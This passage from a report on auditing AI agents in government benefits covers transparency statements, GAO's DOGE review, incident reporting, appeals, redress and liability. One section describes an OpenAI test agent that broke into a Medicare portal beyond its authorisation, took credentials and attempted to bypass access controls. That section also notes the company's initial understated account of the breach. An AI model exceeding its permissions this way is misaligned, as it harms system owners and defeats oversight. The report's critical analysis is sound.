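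Australian agencies must also publish AI transparency statements. Researchers at the Australian National University track these statements and mark passages that use template language. They marked two passages in the audit office's own statement, *ANAO’s artificial intelligence transparency statement*, including the one that names its accountable officials. The rest of the statement is more specific, listing three applications that contain AI, describing a trial of Microsoft Copilot and saying that staff check software updates for new AI functions before installing them.

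An auditor can test compliance by comparing an agency's published statement with its internal register and with the software its staff use. Counting published statements is a weak test, because a statement can be vague or out of date. Auditors have reason to expect gaps, since few of the agencies with authority to automate decisions disclose on their websites that they do so.

### GAO's review of DOGE

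All of these audits relied on the agency to hand over evidence, which agencies do not always do. GAO's review of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was not about AI agents, but the auditors had to answer questions that would also arise in an audit of one. President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 and told agencies to give its central office full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to find out which systems DOGE's teams could access at six agencies and whether the teams followed the security rules.

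GAO worked on the review from March 2025 to September 2026. Its *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, and the weather and oceans agency, NOAA. GAO could not determine whether team members were able to view personal information or change data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests.

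Only three agencies gave GAO any information about security controls. The Department of Education supplied signed copies of its security rules for five of the six team members, but did not answer repeated requests for the sixth. The consumer bureau provided evidence that four team members had completed security training, but none for the rest.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) sets out the agencies' reasons. The consumer bureau, the Department of Education and the securities regulator cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden" and accused GAO of misunderstanding how the government manages its executives. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. *Agencies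 withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies in total challenged GAO's authority.

GAO replied that it had ample authority and that none of these reasons reduced its right to the information. It had routinely obtained similar material in earlier cybersecurity audits and was bound to the same confidentiality as the head of the agency, which is a good answer to the concern about sensitive information. The fear that documents might surface in a lawsuit is easier to understand, but GAO and the agencies had settled such concerns before. NOAA's argument would have the widest effect because, if it were correct, the party in control of Congress could prevent the other party from having the government audited.

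The review does not prove that DOGE misused any data. Where GAO had enough evidence to reach conclusions, they were mixed. At the Treasury, it found weak controls and one case in which a team member had not properly secured information. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no sign that DOGE staff had opened the personnel systems they had asked to use. Agencies that withhold records therefore lose the chance to have an auditor clear them. Agencies also refused to provide information for a separate GAO report on DOGE's staff, according to *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026).

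GAO can sue for withheld records, but it has rarely done so, and a lawsuit takes time. DOGE's temporary central organisation had closed almost three months before GAO's report came out. The benefits ministry replaces its model every eighteen months, the length of GAO's review, so if it delayed its answers, it could replace the model before the audit was finished. It would be safer to give auditors standing access to the agent's records from the day it goes live.

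### Agents that do audit work

Audit offices have started to use AI themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit relied heavily on it to find overlaps between energy-saving subsidies and legal obligations, according to *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026). *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) describes early experiments with agents at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, where both authors work.

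The Swiss idea is to let an agent run tools that auditors already use, such as programs that extract accounting entries or look for anomalies. Willig and Schreyer recommend giving the agent access to these tools in stages. It might begin with one tool for searching documents, so that auditors can judge the quality of its answers. Later it could compare figures from a document with a financial table, and eventually run several tools in sequence and draft a summary. Auditors approve the list of tools, and the software logs every use.

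In one illustration, an auditor asks an AI agent to find suspicious accounting entries for a quarter. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, finds 127 anomalies and passes 23 high-risk entries to the auditor. This would save a lot of reading, but an auditor who looked only at those 23 could not tell whether the agent had missed anything in the 15,293 entries where it found no anomaly, so someone still has to check a sample of them.

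Willig and Schreyer acknowledge that many public databases were not designed for automated analysis, that incomplete records make the results unreliable, and that the models may be biased. Audit offices also need money and specialists to run such systems, and auditors need training. The article describes what agents could do but gives no error rates from the experiments. Their later article, *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026), cites an estimate by the four largest accounting firms, which are investing in the technology, that agents will contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029.

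The auditor's agent needs checking too, and the greatest danger is that it resembles the agent under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what happens when an internal audit team uses an agent from the same model family. They assume that the second agent would miss about 90% of the errors the first one misses, for the same reasons, and that the team would report 60% of what it found. Of 100 errors that the benefit agent failed to notice, the auditing agent would then catch about 10, and about six would reach the audit report. Neither percentage was measured, but the calculation shows why an audit with a second agent can look thorough and still find very little.

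Adding more agents helps less than one might expect. If n reviewers have a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two. That implies a correlation of 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The judges in the test rated pieces of text, so the figure for audits could differ.

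A second check often works better without AI. A simple program can compare every refusal letter with the payment system, and a person can read the medical report. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes a division of labour, developed over 15 sessions with practitioners, in which people decide whether a possible failure matters in its context.

The audit office should meet the standards it applies to the ministry by giving its agent a named owner and limited permissions, keeping the logs, and disclosing which model it uses. Somebody outside the office should also be able to test the agent. Australia already has an Independent Auditor who examines the national audit office, and some audit offices invite colleagues from other countries to review their work. Either reviewer could take a hundred claims the agent had passed, decide them by hand, and publish the number of errors it had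 missed.

### What to publish and what to protect

The ministry has legitimate reasons to keep some of this evidence from the public. A list of the agent's permissions and weaknesses would help an attacker, the rules it uses to detect fraud would help a fraudster, and the sample of refused claims contains medical records. Even an error rate might identify a patient if it covers only the psychiatric reports from a small clinic that sends the ministry 50 claims a year.

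These are reasons to limit publication, but not to refuse the auditors access. The audit office can see everything, give parliament the sensitive parts in confidence and publish the rest. The public version should include the error rate for refusals, the dates on which each model was in use, the share of cases the auditors could not reconstruct and the recommendations the ministry has not carried out. The auditors can describe a security fault after the ministry has corrected it.

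Giving auditors full access still creates a privacy risk. If they copy thousands of medical files, the audit office becomes another target for hackers. They could work inside the ministry's systems instead, but then the ministry controls the computers they use to audit it. A reasonable compromise is for the auditors to read the files there with their own tools and take away only their findings and hashes of the documents, which would reveal any later changes.

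Cryptography may eventually reduce the conflict between auditing and confidentiality. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes using such proofs to verify communications between agents while keeping their content secret. A ministry might be able to prove that its agent followed an approved procedure when it requested a medical report. The proof would not show whether the agent understood the report, so an auditor would still have to read the report to check.

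The audit office should decide what the public version leaves out, because the ministry has an interest in hiding embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. The office should hear the ministry's objections first, and list the kinds of information it removed and the reason for each. If the ministry refuses to hand over evidence, the office should publish the refusal too, as GAO did.

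## Incidents, appeals and correcting past decisions

An audit of 400 refused disability claims can show that the ministry wrongly refused thousands, but it identifies only the dozen or so in the sample. Somebody still has to find the other claimants, decide their claims again and pay them.

Suppose the agent decides 500,000 cases a year and wrongly refuses 0.5% of them for 18 months, the working life of one model. That affects 3,750 people, and how much they lose depends mainly on how soon someone notices the errors.

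### From error to compensation

| Stage | Who must act | What happens in the benefits service |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Nobody, because nobody knows yet | The agent reads 20 metres as 200 and enters a refusal |
| Detection | Reviewers, caseworkers, auditors or the claimant | Somebody compares the refusal with the medical report |
| Containment | The responsible official | The agent loses its permission to enter refusals |
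| Notification | The responsible official and the supplier | The supplier, the regulator, the minister and the claimants learn of the fault |
| Correction | Officials with the legal power to decide claims | They decide the affected claims again and order payment of arrears |
| Compensation | The ministry, or a court if the ministry refuses | Claimants receive money for losses that the arrears do not cover |

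If the benefit is worth €600 a month and the ministry finds the fault at the end of the 18 months, the average claimant has waited nine months. The ministry owes claimants an average of about €5,400 each, or €20 million in all. If nobody notices the fault for another seven years, the total is about €209 million, assuming all of them would have stayed entitled.

Taking away the agent's permission prevents new refusals but leaves the old ones in force. Letters may still be waiting in the post room, and another department may have cancelled a travel pass because of a refusal. The official has to stop these consequences too. Engineers should copy the agent's logs, prompt and settings before they repair anything, or the repair may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

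Officials can report a fault before they are certain about it, although they often want to wait. The first notice can state what they know, what they are still checking and when they will write again.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent that the American company OpenAI was running in an internal test entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government had not bought, deployed or approved the agent, so Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, had no register entry for it, no log of its reasoning and no way to switch it off.

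The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agent's task was to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them, it took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

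| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the intrusion | 93 |
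| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 98 |

Some accounts date the entry to 19 June because it was already early morning in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs, a search it began after its agent broke into Hugging Face in July. It sent its notice of the breach to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours.

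The 54 days before discovery suggest that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, because it had the records but had not examined them. The next 30 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew something had happened. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, points out that OpenAI had staff and registered lobbyists in Australia who knew how to reach ministers' offices. The government then took nine days to inform its own National Cyber Security Coordinator and AI Safety Institute, so a legal deadline for companies would have removed only part of the delay.

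The known effects were limited, and OpenAI reported no access to any individual's medical or crime records. At Services Australia, the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review also found activity at three other bodies. Systems at the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales returned technical settings and logs. Systems at Victoria's health department returned settings and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI could not tell whether this Victorian material was meant to be public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public.

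Albanese likewise said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that there was no evidence the intrusion had affected any individual, but he called it unacceptable and criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been "in any way compromised". This assessment was premature, because Albanese had just announced a forensic investigation and said that the agent had written files to an internal server.

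OpenAI's first account was also too reassuring. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for both the intrusion and its response, and said it had tightened network restrictions and monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that OpenAI conceded it had botched the handling of the incident.

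Stone asked officials how much staff time the investigation had taken and what other work they had postponed, but nobody could say. Stone also objects that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs. The correction about credentials supports this point, because Services Australia had to begin its investigation with a description that turned out to be wrong.

### The rules Australia has proposed since

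When Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September, he also announced a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that by 29 September the government had also ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice were inadequate, but that the company's later co-operation was constructive. It also found fault with the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit an unintended intrusion. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

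The review made 18 recommendations, including that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, even when an agent merely misbehaves. Albanese accepted all 18 on 10 November and announced plans to make reporting mandatory. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce standards on companies with the most advanced models. These companies would have to notify the government rapidly of such incidents and could face financial penalties. The government has not yet specified the penalties and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

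It remains unclear whether the June intrusion broke any Australian law. Australia's general duty to report data breaches covers personal information, so it would not normally apply to aggregate statistics. The new duty would fill that gap, but it will work only if the government also provides a contact point that somebody monitors at night and at weekends.

### Reporting and explanation duties in the EU AI Act

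Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

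The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and in any event within the deadlines below. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A ministry that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority.

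| EU rule | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, general rule | 15 days after becoming aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Significant incident at an essential service | First warning within 24 hours |

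It is unclear whether the misread walking distances would count as a serious incident. If the agent refused people more often because of their nationality, that would breach rules against discrimination, and the provider would have to report it. An ordinary reading error may breach only national benefits law, even if it affects 3,750 people. In that case, the ministry would have to rely on its contract and its own rules to get the fault reported. Article 73 would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI's test model was not a high-risk system on the market.

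Article 86 gives people affected by decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI, including benefit systems, a right to an explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The body that made the decision must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If the ministry answered that the agent had recorded a walking distance of 200 metres, the claimant would see the mistake at once. If it answered only that the claim "did not meet the mobility criteria", the claimant would have no way to spot the mistake, and the ministry could still argue that it had complied.

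Articles 73 and 86 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but both depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. In practice, they should therefore take effect for benefits when the Act's postponed logging duties do, on 2 December 2027, or in August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use.

Some claimants already have a similar right under the GDPR if a decision was fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person can ask which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 matters most when an official took part in the decision, because the GDPR right may not apply.

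### Why appeals miss systematic errors

An appeal corrects the decision in one person's case, and only if that person appeals in time. Suppose 10% of the 3,750 wrongly refused claimants do so, along with 5% of the roughly 221,000 claimants the ministry correctly refuses over the same 18 months. The tribunals would then receive about 11,400 appeals, of which only 375 would involve the agent's error. With 25 hearing centres, each would receive about one such case every five weeks.

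A judge who allows one of these appeals will probably conclude that somebody misread a report, order payment and move on to the next case. The other 3,375 people get nothing. Some may be too ill to appeal, and others may trust the letter or not know that a report said something different.

People who never appeal can have stronger cases than those who do. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, reversed most of the unappealed fraud findings that its automated system, MiDAS, had made without human review. An agency can also pay the few people who complain and leave the rule unchanged, as Australia did when its tribunal ruled against Robodebt in unpublished decisions.

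Systematic errors also occur when people make the decisions. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported an official estimate that the government had underpaid 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total. Officials applying complicated rules by hand had made many of the errors, some of which dated back to 1985. An agent can repeat an error faster and more uniformly, but it can also leave a log that makes the affected people easier to find.

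Tribunals can help by recording their reasons for overturning decisions in a form that a computer can count. If ten judges in different cities recorded "walking distance misread", the ministry would have a reason to search its other cases for the same error. The responsible official should have to begin that search once a set number of similar appeals succeed.

### How the ministry finds and corrects the cases

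The agent refused about 225,000 claims in the 18 months. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 56,000 hours, or a year's work for 32 officials. The ministry can instead have a program compare every distance in the agent's notes with the numbers in the medical report.

Suppose the program flags 9,000 refusals, and officials find that 3,000 of them were wrong. To estimate how many cases the program missed, they also read a random 1,000 of the 216,000 files it did not flag. If three of those decisions were wrong, the program probably missed about 650 people, although the true number could be anywhere from 130 to 1,900. The three files may have something in common, such as handwriting, that lets the ministry improve the search. The two reviews take about 2,500 hours in total.

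The search must cover every period in which the fault could have occurred. Engineers who assume the fault was limited to one model could miss later cases if the cause was a prompt instruction that stayed in place for the next model. If the ministry has lost the records, it should decide the claim in the person's favour unless it has good evidence against the claim.

A ministry should immediately stop collecting money from everyone in the affected group, before it checks individual files. A pause does little harm if a debt later proves genuine, but a family that loses its home because of a false debt may never get it back. The ministry also has to recall cases from private debt collectors and correct the information it gave to other departments.

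Officials then need a legal power to reopen decisions after the deadline for appeal. Under section 44 of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code, an authority must generally withdraw an unlawful refusal of benefits even after it has become final, but arrears go back no more than four years. A claimant who learned of the mistake seven years after the refusal would lose about three years of payments because of the authority's error. A ministry that introduces an agent could ask parliament to lift such limits for errors the agent made.

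The ministry should decide the claims again without waiting for people to apply. Its letter can state what went wrong, what the new decision is and when the money will arrive. Some claimants will have died, and the ministry owes their arrears to their estates. It should also make sure that a large back payment does not push a person over the savings limit for another benefit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

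The Dutch childcare benefits case shows how expensive it becomes to correct decisions when the work starts late. The Dutch tax authority paid the benefits in advance and checked them afterwards. Under its reading of the law, a parent who could not prove they had paid the last €100 of a €13,000 childcare bill might have to repay the entire year's benefit. Officials also treated many small mistakes as fraud and refused ordinary repayment plans to the parents who had made them. Many families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

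From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model, which was not an agent, to choose applications for closer checks. The model gave applicants a higher risk score if they did not have Dutch nationality. Officials made the decisions without knowing why the model had selected a file. The model affected who was checked, but the all-or-nothing rule caused the enormous debts, so a more accurate model would not have ended the harm.

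Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict rule for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the court did not change its position until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

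That winter the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It expected this to be quick because nobody would have to calculate individual losses first. It also had to freeze victims' debts and pay off many of them, since creditors would otherwise have taken the money.

Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied, and the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The first budget for repair was about €500 million, but the estimated cost had passed €5 billion by 2022 and has increased since. The fixed payment was more than some families had lost, but far too little for others, who had to go through a long assessment of their actual losses. Many of them were still waiting in 2025, eight years after the ombudsman's report.

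The Dutch authority had to reconstruct old files by hand and often could not establish why it had stopped a payment. A ministry with full records could have identified which applicants it had harmed much sooner, though the government would still have had to be willing to admit that the rule was wrong.

### When the state has to pay

Arrears are money the ministry owed from the start. Compensation covers further losses, such as an eviction, loan interest or an illness that worsened without care. Most legal systems make compensation much harder to obtain than arrears.

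In England an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. The claimant has to prove a recognised wrong such as negligence, and courts are reluctant to find that an authority administering a statutory scheme owed a duty of care to each person. Departments sometimes make voluntary payments instead.

German law makes the state pay compensation when an official culpably breaches a duty owed to the person harmed. If an AI agent caused the harm, the claimant would have to identify an official's fault in choosing, configuring or supervising it. The claim also fails if the claimant carelessly did not use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. Someone who did not appeal a plausible refusal could therefore face a dispute over whether that was careless.

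The US government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has consented to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by government employees, but excludes independent contractors and choices that involve policy discretion. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), officials had wrongly ended several people's disability benefits, and those people sought damages for the hardship they suffered before the benefits were restored. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had provided a way to restore the benefits but had not included compensation for that hardship.

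State courts can be more generous. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people falsely accused of fraud through the MiDAS system to seek damages under the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, seven years after the claimants sued.

### Recovering the money from suppliers

A ministry that pays claimants may try to recover its costs through an indemnity, a supplier's promise to cover certain losses. Arrears will rarely qualify, because the ministry would have owed that money even if the agent had worked perfectly. It can more plausibly claim interest, compensation and the cost of the search.

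Indemnities usually have a limit. Paying each of the 3,750 claimants €1,000 in compensation would cost the ministry €3.75 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of €2 million, the ministry would have to pay the remaining €1.75 million. The supplier may also blame the ministry's prompt, or may no longer exist when someone discovers the error. The contract should keep the indemnity in force for as long as claimants can reopen decisions, and require insurance for the same period.

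Claimants can rarely sue the supplier directly for a lost benefit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for a refused payment. It could therefore help someone injured by a defective agent in a power grid. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

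### Proposals for stricter liability

Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues for enforceable accountability when agencies or their suppliers use AI. In Sill's example, a screening system wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious. The applicant may eventually receive the money, but the review delays it, and ordinary appeals rarely compensate for a delay.

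Under strict liability, the claimant would have to prove only that the agent made an error and that the error caused a loss. This suits cases where many companies and officials contributed to the system, because the claimant could not realistically identify which of them was at fault. The main objection is that taxpayers would fund the compensation, so the officials responsible might hardly notice. Agencies might avoid useful agents or become slower to admit mistakes. Someone wrongly refused by an agent would also receive compensation that someone wrongly refused by an official in the same circumstances would not.

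The objection about taxpayers is weaker if the money comes from the budget of the unit that runs the agent and parliament sees the total each year. Unequal treatment is a better argument for extending compensation to victims of officials' systematic errors than for withholding it. A schedule of fixed payments, with a way for people who lost more to claim more, would limit the cost of lawsuits. The Dutch experience suggests that the payments should vary with the size and length of the loss, and that the ministry should identify the victims itself where its records allow.

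If suppliers were strictly liable, they would add the risk to their prices, and small ones might leave the market. A model company also cannot foresee how each ministry will write its instructions. It would be fairer to make the ministry liable to the claimant in every case, and let it recover compensation from the supplier for faults the supplier could control.

Australia is also considering changes to criminal law. Its review included options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if its directors didn't know, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar offence for AI, courts could punish a company for leaving a test agent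 unsupervised, without proof that anyone intended a break-in.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own logs, but a company that expects prosecution might search less carefully for old incidents, or not search at all. Parliament could reduce that risk by lowering the penalty for companies that report promptly and completely, and raising it for companies that find an intrusion and stay silent.
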